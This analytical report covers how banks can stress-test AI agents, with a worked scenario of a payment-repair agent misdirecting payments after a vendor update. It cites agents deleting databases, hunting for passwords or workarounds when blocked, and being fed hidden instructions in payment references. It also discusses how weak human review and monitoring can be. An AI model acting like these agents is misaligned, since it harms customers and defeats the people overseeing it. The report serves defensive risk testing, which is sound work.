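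Many firms are right to hold off on scenarios about a payments agent. But agents with much less than broad autonomy can still fail seriously. The held-payments agent works within predefined rules, as agents do at 46% of the surveyed firms. The survey categories also describe what firms intend their agents to do, and an agent meant only to make recommendations may still hold credentials that let it change records.

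Human approval can also be weaker than it sounds. Suppose an agent recommends decisions on 2,000 held payments a day, and five staff, each working seven hours, approve its recommendations. They have about 63 seconds per payment, including time to check the agent's evidence. With so little time, some will probably read only the agent's summary and click "approve". Counting their approval as a full independent safeguard would overstate the protection, so the bank should measure how many deliberately wrong recommendations they catch.

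Firms may have more agents than their managers realise, because suppliers can add them to existing products. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports lawyers' warnings that the FCA has detected failings in the use of AI at more than 200 financial firms. These failings may not involve agents, so the report is only indirect evidence, but it makes it harder to assume that firms have accurate inventories of their agents and tight limits on what those agents can do.

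Perhaps the most important reason not to wait is that many firms already use coding agents. The Replit deletion and the Kiro outage both involved coding agents, which did damage without needing authority over payments or trades. At a bank, such an agent could delete a database that payments depend on or introduce an error into the screening software. A firm with no payments agent can therefore still have a plausible agent scenario for its payments service.

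Surveys disagree about how common autonomous agents are, partly because they use different definitions. CIO Dive reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found in June that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. That is about 58% of all firms, compared with the Bank's 2%. The gap may be smaller than it looks if the Alliance counted agents that act within rules or with approval. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* describes a global survey in which only about 21% of firms had moved agents beyond the pilot stage. Alexander and Xiao (2026) warn in *An agentic bank?* that claims of AI adoption deserve scepticism because the terms have no clear definition. A firm can avoid this confusion by listing each agent's actual permissions.

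Adoption may also move faster than a testing programme. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported the research company Gartner's forecast that 40% of financial firms would be using agents by the end of 2026. By October, 80% of the firms in the Bank's full survey had them. The two figures cover different groups of firms, but they suggest that a bank should not rely on a slow rollout. If it waits to run tests until an agent has authority over payments, it may discover only then that nobody can stop the agent without stopping the service.

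Firms whose agents have little autonomy thus have a good reason to choose a modest scenario. Most firms could begin with a coding agent that damages a system, or with staff who approve an agent's bad recommendations. Firms planning to give an agent control over payments should test a scenario in which it misuses that control before the agent goes live, while its permissions are still easy to change.

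### Whether laboratory incidents count

Many of the best-documented incidents happened in tests, where the agents often lacked the usual safeguards or had been told to attack computer systems. If scenario writers treat every test failure as a forecast, they will exaggerate the danger and lose the confidence of the managers who have to take part.

Discarding all of this evidence would go too far, because the Replit deletion, the Kiro outage and the gym booking happened in ordinary use, and the Georgia case arose in office work. Tests may also dominate the public record because developers keep and search the transcripts. The proportions might be different if banks examined their agents' logs as thoroughly.

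A test can establish that a model is capable of an action without showing how often the conditions for it arise at work. To use a laboratory incident in a scenario, a firm can compare its conditions with the firm's own:

| Condition in the test | What the firm should ask |
|---|---|
| The task | Does our agent get tasks like this, or was the model told to attack something? |
| The obstacle | Do our systems return similar errors or refusals? |
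| The safeguards | Did the test turn off protections that our agent has, and have we checked that ours work? |
| The access | Could our agent reach the same kind of tool, password or web page? |

The university case is a good basis for a payments scenario, because a payments agent will also encounter tools that return errors. In the scenario, the agent could look for another way to check a payee. The Hugging Face break-in is a weaker basis, because a payments agent would never receive a hacking exercise.

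How much this objection matters also depends on the type of test the bank plans. Unrealistic conditions can make the result of an elicitation test useless, but an assumed-failure test does not depend on how often the agent misbehaves. Banks rehearse the loss of a data centre without knowing how often it will fail, and they can rehearse an agent's misbehaviour in the same way. For this type of test, laboratory evidence only has to show that the starting point is credible. The bank still has to use the other three checks to confirm that it has a suitable agent and that the agent's permissions allow the harm.

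### Working back from a breached tolerance

Choosing scenarios from known incidents can leave a bank prepared only for failures that others have already had. In reverse stress testing, the bank assumes that a service has exceeded its impact tolerance, then works backwards to identify possible causes. Banks already use this method for their finances, where they assume the business has failed and ask which losses could have caused it.

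Suppose a bank has set a correctness tolerance of 200 wrong payments reaching other banks. The exercise starts by assuming that a 201st has reached another bank. People who know the payment systems, the agents and the fraud controls then list the ways this could happen and what each would require.

| Route to 201 wrong payments | What would have to be true | What the bank concludes |
|---|---|---|
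| The held-payments agent releases doubtful cases | The queue holds enough doubtful cases, and nothing limits the number of releases | Plausible on a busy day |
| The agent switches off the name-matching rule | Enough customers send money to the wrong account before staff notice | Plausible over several days |
| The agent marks one fraudster's account as verified | About 200 customers pay that account before anyone complains | Unlikely, unless the agent marks many accounts |
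| A coding agent introduces an error into the screening software | The change goes live without a careful review | Plausible if reviewers approve code they have not read |

The bank then applies the four checks to the plausible routes and turns those that pass into scenarios. It may also find a weakness that several routes share. Here, nothing makes the held-payments agent pause after an unusual number of releases. If the payment system stopped the agent after 100 releases until a person had reviewed them, the agent could not exceed the tolerance by releasing doubtful cases unless that review also failed. The limit would not help with the name-matching rule, because payments that the software never holds do not need releasing.

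After making such a change, the bank can work backwards again to see which routes remain. Similarly, Nagaraj and Lee's mathematical risk measure for a single agent produces the set of control arrangements that would keep the harm acceptable, rather than one number. A bank can make a rougher version by noting which combinations of limits, approvals and narrower permissions would block each route.

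The method depends on the participants, who may overlook an agent inside a supplier's product or invent an elaborate chain of events because they already know how it must end. The checks on permissions and coincidences help remove such chains. If no route to a breach remains, the bank should review its list of credentials and its tolerance, since an agent can seem harmless only because the tolerance is too high.

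## Setting severity, with a worked payments example

Once a bank has found a plausible way for an agent to fail, it has to decide how severe to make the failure in the scenario. The trigger is a poor guide to severity. Suppose one agent breaks into another company's test server and staff shut it down within a minute, while a second agent starts changing payees' account numbers after a routine software update and runs until the afternoon. The break-in would attract more attention but would not delay or misdirect any payments, whereas the changed account numbers could take the payments service outside its impact tolerance.

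### Severity as a result

Steven Hine, a resilience specialist, argues in Risk and Resilience Hub's *Scenario Testing* (2026) that plausibility is an input to a test and severity is its outcome. For example, a firm might label the loss of an important supplier for 24 hours "moderate", but find when it works through the scenario properly that manual queues grow, approvals hold up work and staff miss deadlines later in the process. Hine thinks firms that fix the severity in advance tend to soften their assumptions and design tests they will pass.

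Taken literally, this would mean a firm couldn't choose between scenarios until it had run them all. Hine suggests testing widely and lightly at first, then going deeper where the service behaves unexpectedly. A firm can also estimate a scenario's effect beforehand from a few figures, then use the exercise to check those figures.

For an outage, the main figures are how many resources are missing and for how long. For an agent that is still running, they are:

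- how many records it changes per hour
- how long it runs before someone stops it
- what share of its changes are wrong
- how long staff need to check each change, and how many staff can do it
- how much of the damage is permanent.

How long the agent runs is particularly important because its unexpected actions can be difficult to spot in real time, and the problems can compound while it keeps working (Galletti, 2026, *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*). The date also matters because the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational resilience impact tolerances for important business services* applies tolerances at peak times as well as in normal conditions. A payments scenario set on the day before payday is harsher than the same scenario a week later.

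Listing the figures also makes the scenario easier to challenge. In Naim and Baruh's sponsored interview, *Industrialising the challenge process*, Patrick Naim argues that a scenario is unlikely to help anyone make a decision if changing its assumptions does not change the outcome. He also warns against false precision, since the figures mix data with expert judgement and can only give a reasonable order of magnitude.

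### Writing a correctness tolerance

A bank can measure the effect on the service only if it has decided what counts as failure. Shelby proposes that tolerances for AI-dependent services cover correctness as well as downtime. The firm would check the model against cases with known answers and set thresholds that trigger a fallback. Shelby does not give sample wording, so the steps and figures below are illustrative.

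The bank first needs a definition of "wrong action" that a clerk can apply, such as "a payment that the bank sent to an account the customer did not choose". This excludes payments that customers misdirect themselves. A definition such as "incorrect output" is too vague for a clerk to apply.

The limit should usually be a count rather than a percentage, because in a large service even a tiny percentage of errors can harm many people. A bank that sends a million payments a day is still 99.9% accurate after misdirecting 1,000 of them. The count should be based on the harm those payments cause. For example, if the bank can arrange same-day emergency money for only 200 customers, then 200 is a defensible limit, because beyond that some customers could miss their rent or be unable to buy food. A large bank would breach a limit of zero so often that staff would stop treating a breach as urgent.

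The bank can catch slow errors by adding up all wrong payments that share a cause, however long they take to accumulate. It should also measure time from the first wrong action, since measuring from discovery would reward noticing late.

A tolerance for customer payments might then read:

> The service is outside tolerance if a single cause has led to more than 200 payments to accounts that customers did not choose. It is also outside tolerance if, 24 hours after the first wrong change to a payee record, the bank has not checked and corrected every record that the same cause may have affected.

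The count limit caps how many customers lose money, and the time limit caps how long the bank operates with payee records it cannot trust. The time limit turns the PRA's principle about insufficient integrity into something staff can measure.

During an incident, nobody will know exactly how many payments are wrong, but staff can estimate the number by checking a random sample. If four of 100 altered records are wrong, the best estimate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 10%. Among 7,200 altered records, that means between about 80 and 715 errors. The bank should act on the higher figure, because the total keeps growing while staff collect a larger sample.

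Monitoring is harder when a supplier runs the model, as Shelby acknowledges, because the firm may be unable to see inside it. But the bank can still watch what the agent does to the bank's records. For example, it can set an alarm for a sudden rise in account numbers changed per hour without the supplier's help.

### What drives expected harm

A bank comparing several agents may also want a rough figure for the harm each could cause. Nagaraj and Lee's version of the loan-loss formula gives one:

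*Expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity given harm × blast radius*

The probability depends on how many steps the agent takes before someone reviews its work. If each step has a chance *h* of being harmful, the chance that a step is harmless is 1 − *h*. The chance that all *T* steps are harmless is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *T* times, so the probability of at least one harmful action is:

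*1 − (1 − h)^T*

With *h* = 0.0001, or one harmful step in 10,000, and *T* = 5,000, the probability of at least one harmful step is about 39%. An agent that almost never errs on a single step can therefore be quite likely to err during a long run. Nagaraj and Lee's formula gives about 63% for 10,000 steps, which is less than double, although they write that doubling the steps raises the probability more than proportionally. The formula also assumes that steps fail independently. A model that has misread a rule is likely to repeat the mistake, so the formula is better at estimating whether something will go wrong than how many times it will.

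Severity is the size of the loss multiplied by the share the bank cannot recover. The recoverable share is the chance of detecting the error in time multiplied by the chance of then correcting it. Suppose a wrong payment averages £900, the bank detects 80% of errors in time, and it recovers the money in half of those cases. The recoverable share is 40%, so severity is £540 per payment. If the agent's blast radius is 200 payments, expected harm is 0.39 × £540 × 200, or about £42,000.

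An assumed-failure test sets the probability of failure to one. The figure in this example then rises to £108,000, and only severity and blast radius determine how bad the scenario is.

### Why the factors can worsen together

Multiplying three averages gives the right answer only if the factors vary independently. Suppose an agent has nine ordinary days and one bad day out of every ten, with these invented figures:

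| | Probability of harm | Severity per payment | Blast radius | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 10% | £100 | 10 payments | £100 |
| Bad day | 90% | £500 | 100 payments | £45,000 |
| Average of each column | 18% | £140 | 19 payments | £4,590 |

Multiplying the averages of the three factors gives about £479. The true average is £4,590, almost ten times as much, because the three factors are high on the same day.

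Nagaraj and Lee found the same pattern in a simulation of 500,000 customer sessions. In 3% of sessions, an attack made harmful actions more likely, made recovery harder and widened the agent's reach. The average loss was $1,775 per session, while multiplying the separate averages gave $838. Sessions with an attack made up 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. The parameters are illustrative, so the result demonstrates the mechanism but not how large the effect would be at a real bank.

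The common cause can be a supplier's model update rather than an attacker. Nagaraj and Lee warn that such an update can change every factor at once. A new model might make more wrong changes, describe them in wording that does not trigger the bank's alerts, and use a permission that the old model never used. A scenario that changes only the error rate after an update would probably be too mild.

### Harm that no one can reverse

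Some harm cannot be undone, even in part. Once another company has seen a customer's records, a bank cannot reverse the disclosure, and it may never get back a payment that the recipient has spent. Nagaraj and Lee claim that no amount of spending on detection can substitute for preventing such harm.

The proof concerns the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions. In the example, a catastrophic action occurs in about 0.59% of sessions and costs at least $50,000. Those sessions make up more than half of the worst 1%, so even if the firm eliminates every other loss, the average loss there is at least about $29,500, compared with the firm's limit of $2,500. Faster recovery does not help because there is nothing to recover, so the firm has to make the action less likely or impossible.

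The proof rests on the assumption that reviewers cannot stop the catastrophic action before it takes effect. Nagaraj and Lee accept that if review can block some of these actions, it can partly replace prevention, and they describe their result as a claim about how a particular system's controls work. The assumption is reasonable for a payment that leaves within seconds, but not for one that the bank first holds for an hour.

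Even with such a hold, reviewers would need to block more than 98% of the catastrophic actions to bring the average simulated loss in the worst 1% below $2,500. That average was about $148,000, because most catastrophic losses were well above the minimum. In another of the paper's simulations, review blocked 90% of the harmful actions it examined, but reviewers could not examine everything. About 660 irreversible events would still have got through in a year with a million sessions.

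The claim is also easy to misapply to an agent that repeats an error, because detection can prevent many later wrong payments even though it cannot reverse the first. Time to detection may therefore matter most in a scenario about a long run of small errors. Prevention is still better where it takes little effort. For example, an agent that corrects the format of payment details may not need permission to change account numbers, and removing that permission eliminates one cause of misdirected payments.

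### The scenario: an agent that repairs payments

The example below uses an invented bank, Marlbridge, and every figure in it is an assumption. A rejected payment is one that the payment network or the receiving bank returns because some of the payment details are wrong. Marlbridge uses an agent built into a vendor's payment software to correct these details and resend the payments.

Real banks are moving towards using AI to repair payments. PYMNTS's *Automation and AI Move Deeper Into Payment Exceptions* (2026) reports that AI, already used to detect payment problems, is starting to diagnose them and recommend repairs. Finastra, which sells payment software to banks, offers a product that recommends repairs to staff. Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) reports that BNY, a large US bank, had AI agents working on tasks that included fixing payments. None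 of these reports describes an agent going wrong as Marlbridge's does.

On Wednesday night, the vendor updates the model. The old version corrected formatting errors, such as a missing zero or a misplaced country code, and sent any other problem to staff. The new version also tries to repair payments to accounts that do not exist. It searches the bank's records for a payee with a similar name and substitutes that payee's account number. The payment then goes through, which is what the agent was instructed to achieve. The agent's credentials have always allowed it to edit any payee field.

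| Figure | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| First wrong change | 6 a.m. on Thursday, the day before payday |
| Records the agent handles | 1,200 per hour |
| Share of those records it makes wrong | 4%, or 48 per hour |
| Payments sent | One per record, within seconds |
| Time to check and correct a record | 20 minutes |
| Staff available to check | 60 at any hour, day or night |
| Time limit | 24 hours from the first wrong change |
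| Limit on wrong payments | 200 |

Staff have to check every record the agent has handled since the update, because its notes describe good and bad repairs in the same words. For each one, they compare the customer's original instruction with the agent's change and confirm the account with the customer or the receiving bank.

### How long recovery takes

One person can check three records an hour, so 60 staff can check 180. The agent handles 1,200 in the same time. Each hour that it runs therefore creates 1,200 ÷ 180, or about 6.67, hours of checking. If staff stop the agent after *t* hours and then start checking, the time from the first error to full recovery is:

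*t + 6.67t = 7.67t hours*

To recover within 24 hours, Marlbridge must stop the agent within about 3.1 hours (24 ÷ 7.67), or by about 9:08 a.m. If stopping the agent takes six hours, recovery takes 46 hours and ends at 4 a.m. on Saturday. Starting the checks while the agent is still running would help only slightly, because the agent would be altering records more than six times as fast as staff could check them.

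The 3.1-hour deadline is the most useful result, since it gives the bank a target for its alarms and for the people who can stop the agent. Based on the time limit alone, staff would have seemed to have most of a day. The limit of 200 wrong payments allows a little longer than the deadline in this case, until about 10:10 a.m. With an error rate of 10%, the agent would reach 200 in an hour and 40 minutes, so the count would become the tighter limit.

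The 46-hour estimate is probably optimistic because it leaves out customers who don't answer the phone at 3 a.m., staff who slow down as they tire, and checks that have to be redone. It also covers only the time needed to correct the records. Some of the money may come back much later or not at all.

### Timeline, injects and decisions

An inject is a piece of information that participants receive at a set time. The timeline follows the six-hour version. Only the organisers see the entries for 6 a.m. and 9:08 a.m.

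| Time | Event or inject | Decision for staff |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 6 a.m. | The agent makes its first wrong change | None |
| 7:30 a.m. | A dashboard shows the agent repairing 97% of rejected payments, up from 82% | Whether to investigate an apparent improvement |
| 8:45 a.m. | Two customers complain that payees have not received money the app shows as paid | Whether to look for a common cause |
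| 9:08 a.m. | The last chance to recover within 24 hours passes | None |
| 10:15 a.m. | Another bank reports 11 payments to an account whose holder matches none of the intended payees | Whether to stop the agent, and who may order it |
| 11 a.m. | The vendor replies that the update is working as designed and that restoring the old version would take four hours | Whether to wait or to revoke the agent's credentials |
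| Noon | The agent has stopped, and staff receive a list of 7,200 records | What to check first, and what to do with newly rejected payments |
| 2 p.m. | An employer's payroll file, due overnight, includes 40 of the 7,200 records | Whether to hold the file for all 1,900 employees |
| 5 p.m. | A journalist asks whether customers' money is missing | What to tell customers before the bank knows who has lost money |
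| Friday, 6 a.m. | The 24-hour limit passes with 3,960 records unchecked | Whether to shorten the checks, and what to tell regulators |
| Saturday, 4 a.m. | Staff finish the last record | Whether to restart the agent, on which version and with which permissions |

The early injects are the hardest to interpret, and the only evidence that arrives in time is an improvement on a dashboard and two ordinary complaints. If staff link the complaints to the update and stop the agent at 8:45 a.m., they finish checking at about 3:05 a.m. on Friday, inside the limit. If they stop it only when the other bank calls at 10:15 a.m., they finish at about 2:35 p.m. on Friday, more than eight hours late. Participants can stop the agent whenever they like, and the organisers can use the formula to adjust the later injects.

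Stopping the agent may also be difficult. If it runs inside the vendor's payment software, staff may not know how to switch it off without stopping all payments. Revoking its credentials should work, provided it does not share them with the rest of the software. Marlbridge would do better to test this in an exercise than to find out during a real incident.

Newly rejected payments keep arriving after the agent stops. If the 60 staff repair them by hand, nobody is left to check the old ones. The calculation assumes that Marlbridge instead returns new rejections to customers and asks them to correct the details. This is inconvenient for customers and will make some of their payments late, so a manager has to explicitly accept these consequences.

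Forty staff could check the 40 payroll records in 20 minutes, and the whole payroll file could then leave on time. To see this option, staff need to sort the 7,200 records by when the bank will next use them. If they work in the order the agent made the changes, they may not reach the payroll records until the file has gone.

A similar official exercise offers some help with the other decisions. Breeden and Mackinnon's letter, *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test* (2023), describes a Bank of England exercise in which an attacker, helped by an insider, changed payee data at two firms at once, and staff confirmed the attack outside business hours. The damage was much the same as in the Marlbridge scenario, though the cause was different. Breeden and Mackinnon urge firms to identify critical payments in advance, prepare messages they can adapt, and have ways to provide emergency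 cash or larger overdrafts at scale. Marlbridge could extend the overdrafts of customers whose payments have gone astray while it looks for the money.

The letter also recommends that firms test sending payments through alternative systems. This would not help Marlbridge at first, because the payee records are wrong and another system would send the money to the same wrong accounts. An exercise could include a suggestion to switch systems, to see whether anyone notices the problem.

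At 6 a.m. on Friday, managers will feel pressure to finish quickly. Cutting each check from 20 minutes to five would clear the remaining 3,960 records in five and a half hours instead of 22, but staff could no longer confirm accounts with customers or other banks. The PRA does not expect a tolerance to force a firm to act inappropriately during a disruption. Missing the limit and continuing with proper checks is probably better, as long as the bank keeps payments from using the unchecked records.

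### Three levels of severity

Marlbridge can make the scenario harder by changing one variable at each level, so that any difference in the result has a clear cause.

| Level | What changes | Agent stopped after | Staff | Records to check | Wrong payments | Recovery from first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting case | 3 hours | 60 | 3,600 | 144 | 23 hours |
| 2 | Staff stop the agent later | 6 hours | 60 | 7,200 | 288 | 46 hours |
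| 3 | Half the staff are available | 6 hours | 30 | 7,200 | 288 | 86 hours |

The bank stays within both limits at the first level, though with only an hour to spare, and exceeds both at the second. The third level adds 40 hours but no wrong payments, because staffing affects how long the records stay unreliable, not how many payments the agent sends. A bank that set only the limit on wrong payments would rate the second and third levels as equally severe.

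The third level may be the most realistic. Keeping 60 people at work around the clock takes three eight-hour shifts, or 180 people who all know how to investigate a payment. Shelby argues that human fallback counts as a control only if the firm has the staff, keeps their skills current and practises often enough. If Marlbridge reduced its repair team when it introduced the agent, the 60 may exist only in the recovery plan, so organisers should base the number on the actual rota.

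The same arithmetic shows where investment would help. Recovering within 24 hours after a six-hour delay would take 134 staff available at any hour. Automated checking could achieve more, and Breeden and Mackinnon recommend that firms develop and test tools to reconcile data before an incident. If a script could safely clear 80% of the records by comparing them with a reliable source, staff at the second level would have 1,440 left to check, and recovery would take 14 hours. Even at the third level, it would take 22 hours.

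A reliable source of payee details is harder to find here than after most data failures. Restoring Wednesday's payee records would remove the agent's errors, but it would also bring back the incorrect details that made some of these payments need repair. The script would have to compare each account with the receiving bank's record of who holds it. Marlbridge would need to arrange access to those records beforehand, and it should treat the 80% figure as an assumption until it has tested the script on real repairs.

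### If a person approves every repair

A manager at Marlbridge might object that none of this could happen if a person approved each repair. Microsoft's *The making of a frontier firm*, a promotional account of AI use at BNY, describes an agent that corrects payment details and submits the result for a person to review. The bank deliberately kept the agent's scope narrow. Validations that once took five or six minutes now take less than 30 seconds.

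Human approval would change Marlbridge's scenario, but how much depends on the time reviewers have for each repair. A full check takes 20 minutes, so checking 1,200 repairs an hour would require 400 people. With 60 people doing full checks, the bank could approve only 180 an hour, leaving 6,120 payments waiting after six hours. The bank would send few wrong payments but would delay many correct ones.

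Suppose instead that ten reviewers spend 30 seconds on each repair, which is just enough to keep up. The agent's summary reads "account number corrected to match payee record". The number does match a payee in the bank's records, but not the one the customer meant. If reviewers still catch half of the wrong repairs, 24 wrong payments go out each hour instead of 48. The bank would reach its limit of 200 after eight hours and 20 minutes, about twice as long as before.

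Approval would halve the number of customers who lose money, but it would barely shorten recovery. Reviewers would miss half of the errors, so staff couldn't rely on their approvals and would have to recheck every record that went through. At six hours, that is 7,056 records instead of 7,200, and recovery takes about 45 hours instead of 46.

The reviewers' refusals could be much more useful than their approvals. If they normally refuse five repairs an hour, the update raises that to about 29. An alarm on the refusal rate could lead the bank to stop the agent after one hour, and staff would then finish checking less than eight hours after the first error. The bank would have to monitor the total across all reviewers, because ten reviewers who each refuse about three repairs an hour may notice nothing unusual in their own queues.

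The organisers should make three changes to the timeline for this version. At 7:30 a.m., participants receive the refusal figures along with the good news about repairs, and have to notice that the two conflict. At 10:15 a.m., the bank's log shows a named employee's approval beside each of the 11 wrong payments, so an investigator may suspect careless staff or fraud before suspecting the agent. When checking begins at noon, managers have to make sure nobody rechecks a repair they approved themselves that morning.

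## Running the test and scoring the result

Marlbridge's 46-hour recovery time is only a calculation, which assumes that a manager can stop the agent at noon, that 60 people can each check three records an hour, and that the bank can list every record the agent handled. A test can show whether those assumptions hold. Estimating how likely the agent is to start changing account numbers requires a different test.

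### Whether the agent fails, and whether the bank copes

An elicitation test counts how often the real agent misbehaves, which helps a bank decide whether the agent is ready to go live and which permissions to remove first. An assumed-failure test takes the misbehaviour as given and examines the staff and systems around the agent.

The assumed-failure test is useful even though a bank may never get a trustworthy failure rate for its agent, because the test measures what happens once the agent has failed. For example, it might show that staff take five hours to stop an agent that is altering 1,200 records an hour. That result holds whether the failure happens once a year or once in 20 years. The bank can compare the five hours with its tolerance and reduce the time by letting the night manager revoke the agent's credentials. Being able to stop an agent and trace its changes would also help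 after failures that nobody has thought of.

The failure rate matters more for other decisions. An assumed-failure test doesn't measure how often an agent fails, so a bank can't use it to decide whether to use the agent at all, or to predict how often the recovery team will have to work overnight. A bank that ran only this kind of test could become very good at recovery and still use an agent that fails too often.

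### Choosing a setting

In a desktop exercise, people talk through a scenario as the organisers hand out injects. It costs little, and senior managers, lawyers and suppliers can take part. It often reveals confusion over authority, such as two teams that each expect the other to stop the agent. But it doesn't test whether a proposed response, such as revoking the agent's credentials, would work or how long it would take.

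A replica environment is a working copy of the bank's systems with invented customers and no connection to the real systems. Staff use their normal tools, and the organisers can let thousands of wrong payments build up. A replica may still have less data, fewer connections or different permissions than the real system. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft on how to describe and test agents, proposes reporting with every result how closely the test setting matched the real one, including its tools, data, permissions and response times.

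A live test uses the real systems, so it has to be small. A bank could revoke the agent's credentials during a quiet hour, or send a few pounds between accounts it owns. Such a test would show whether the stop control works and what else stops when it is used, but it would reveal little about how staff would handle 7,000 suspect records.

Banks can also run an agent in shadow mode, in which it works on real cases but the software records its decisions without carrying them out. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes an agent that screened new customers this way at a Vietnamese bank. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a faulty rule dropped the accent marks from Vietnamese names. A replica full of invented English names would not have exposed the fault. Shadow mode is less useful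 for finding workarounds, because no real system refuses the agent's requests.

### Who or what plays the agent

The organisers also have to decide what will produce the wrong actions.

| Who or what acts | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| A scripted agent, which is a program that takes set wrong actions at set times | Whether new controls or extra staff improve the response, since every run is the same | How an agent reacts when staff block it |
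| A person using the agent's credentials | Whether the controls hold against someone looking for another route | Harm at machine speed, or results that the bank can compare between runs |
| The real model at a fixed version | What this agent does with these tools and instructions | How the next version will behave |

A script is usually the best choice for an assumed-failure test because the organisers know exactly which records it altered and can check the staff's findings against a complete list. The script should run inside the same agent software as the real model and hold the same kind of credentials. Otherwise, staff may practise with a stop control that would not work on the real agent. A person can also choose each new move and have the script repeat it across thousands of records.

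An elicitation test must use the real model, but the real model is awkward for an assumed-failure test because it may behave perfectly all afternoon, leaving 60 people with no failure to respond to. The organisers could instruct it to misbehave, but they would then learn only what it does under those instructions.

### Adding an agent to a TLPT

Shelby points out that an AI system supporting a financial service counts as information and communication technology under DORA, so the law's resilience testing covers it. Because a threat-led penetration test (TLPT) has to imitate attackers, an agent fits best in the test as something an attacker might exploit.

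For example, the testers could open an ordinary customer account and hide instructions in a payment reference. They would check whether the held-payments agent marks an account they control as verified. If it does, they would stop and restore the record before any real customer could pay that account. The bank's defenders would not know about the test, so the bank could realistically measure how long they take to notice.

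The testers should make sure the hostile text cannot affect the agent's next case, which may belong to a real customer. They could then move to a replica, where a script marks hundreds of accounts as verified and the defenders have to find them all.

### Choosing tasks for an elicitation test

An agent that handles routine cases well may still misbehave when a tool fails or two instructions conflict. Hsu and colleagues list the kinds of scenario a balanced set should contain, and the examples here apply them to the held-payments agent.

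| Scenario class | Example |
|---|---|
| Routine and difficult work within the agent's scope | The customer has misspelt the payee's name |
| Cases near or outside its scope | A payment is £1 over the agent's limit |
| Attempts to induce a prohibited action | A customer asks the agent to skip the name check |
| Tool, data or network failures | The payee-checking service stops responding |
| Unclear or conflicting instructions | The agent must empty the queue by five and also pass doubtful cases to staff who have gone home |
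| Hostile input | A payment reference contains instructions to the agent |
| Outdated or inconsistent data | Two records name different owners for one account |
| A delayed handover to a person | The agent asks for help and nobody answers for an hour |
| Failed communication or delegation between agents | A message reports an approval that no manager gave |
| A need to pause safely or recover | The connection drops just after the agent releases a payment |

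Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, offer a way to score the tool failures. They run every task normally, then again with injected faults such as timeouts and error messages, and divide the second success rate by the first. If the held-payments agent settles 96% of cases correctly normally and 72% with faults, it scores 0.75. The score does not show what the agent did in the failed cases. It might have stopped and asked for help, which is harmless, or searched a shared folder for a password, so the bank has to record rule-breaking separately.

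Tuan and Sanyal tested whether software could write better scenarios from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's concepts and rules. For each rule, their method produces at least one case in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should reject a violation, plus cases just above and below any numerical threshold.

To compare this method with simpler ones, researchers had a language model write 1,800 scenarios for finance, insurance and healthcare in the United States and Vietnam. They checked how many of 125 legal requirements the scenarios covered. They also planted 25 faults in test agents' instructions, such as a wrong reporting threshold, and ran the scenarios to see how many of the faults they exposed.

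| What the model received | Legal requirements covered | Planted faults exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's role and industry | 41% | 48% |
| Invented customer types and situations | 33% | 53% |
| Loose passages from the ontology | 45% | 57% |
| The structured ontology | 48% | 40% |

The ontology had clearly better coverage than the invented customer types, and this held when two other models wrote the scenarios. Its lead over the other two methods was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in fault detection. The same model both wrote and judged the scenarios in the main experiment, and Tuan founded the company whose platform the study used.

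The most useful result for a bank may be that every method missed about half of the planted faults. Before trusting a test that finds no faults, a bank could plant some in a copy of its own agent and check whether its scenarios reveal them.

Tuan and Sanyal would approve an agent that passes at least 95% of its scenarios, require manual review if it passes 80% to 95%, and reject it below that, though they describe these thresholds as illustrative. No agent in the study reached 95%. A single pass rate is a poor measure for payments because the 5% of scenarios an approved agent may fail could include both a clumsy message and a payment released to a fraudster. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1% could still have a high average.

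### What 300 clean runs prove

Models can respond differently to the same task, so one successful run proves very little. The arithmetic that limits what a clean live record proves also applies to test runs. If the agent misbehaves in 1% of runs, the chance of 300 clean runs in a row is about 5%, so 300 clean runs rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence. More generally, with no failures in *n* independent runs:

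*upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n*

| Clean runs | Highest rate still possible | What that means at 2,000 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 200 failures a day |
| 300 | 1% | 20 failures a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 failures a day |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 1 failure every 10 days |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. A single failure in 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Hsu and colleagues leave open how many runs are enough when behaviour varies or mistakes are serious. A bank can calculate how many runs it needs from the number of failures it could tolerate in a day, although that may be more runs than is practical.

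The formula also assumes the runs are independent. If the bank gets its 300 runs by repeating 30 tasks ten times each, and the agent's behaviour depends mainly on the task, the evidence is closer to that from 30 runs, and the limit rises to about 10%.

Repeating each task shows whether an agent's failures are concentrated in particular tasks, which a test of varied tasks can miss. Suppose two agents each fail in 10% of runs, but one fails one run in ten on every task, while the other fails every run on three of 30 tasks and never fails on the rest. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish them with a consistency score for each task, *(2p − 1)²*, where *p* is the share of successful runs. The first agent scores 0.64 on every task and the second scores 1. The second is easier to manage because the bank can send the three bad tasks to staff. A high score does not mean that an agent is safe, since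 an agent that fails every run also scores 1.

The tasks also need to include enough situations in which the agent might misbehave. Suppose it misbehaves only when a system blocks it, and blocks occur in 2% of cases. A random sample of 300 cases would contain about six blocks, and six clean results would still allow a failure rate of nearly 40% in blocked cases. The bank would learn more from 300 cases that all involve a block. If every run is clean, at most 1% of blocked cases go wrong, which is no more than about two failures every five days if 40 cases are blocked each day.

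Scoring errors weaken the result further. If the reviewers or the judge model detect only half of the misbehaviour, 300 apparently clean runs would be consistent with a true rate as high as 2%.

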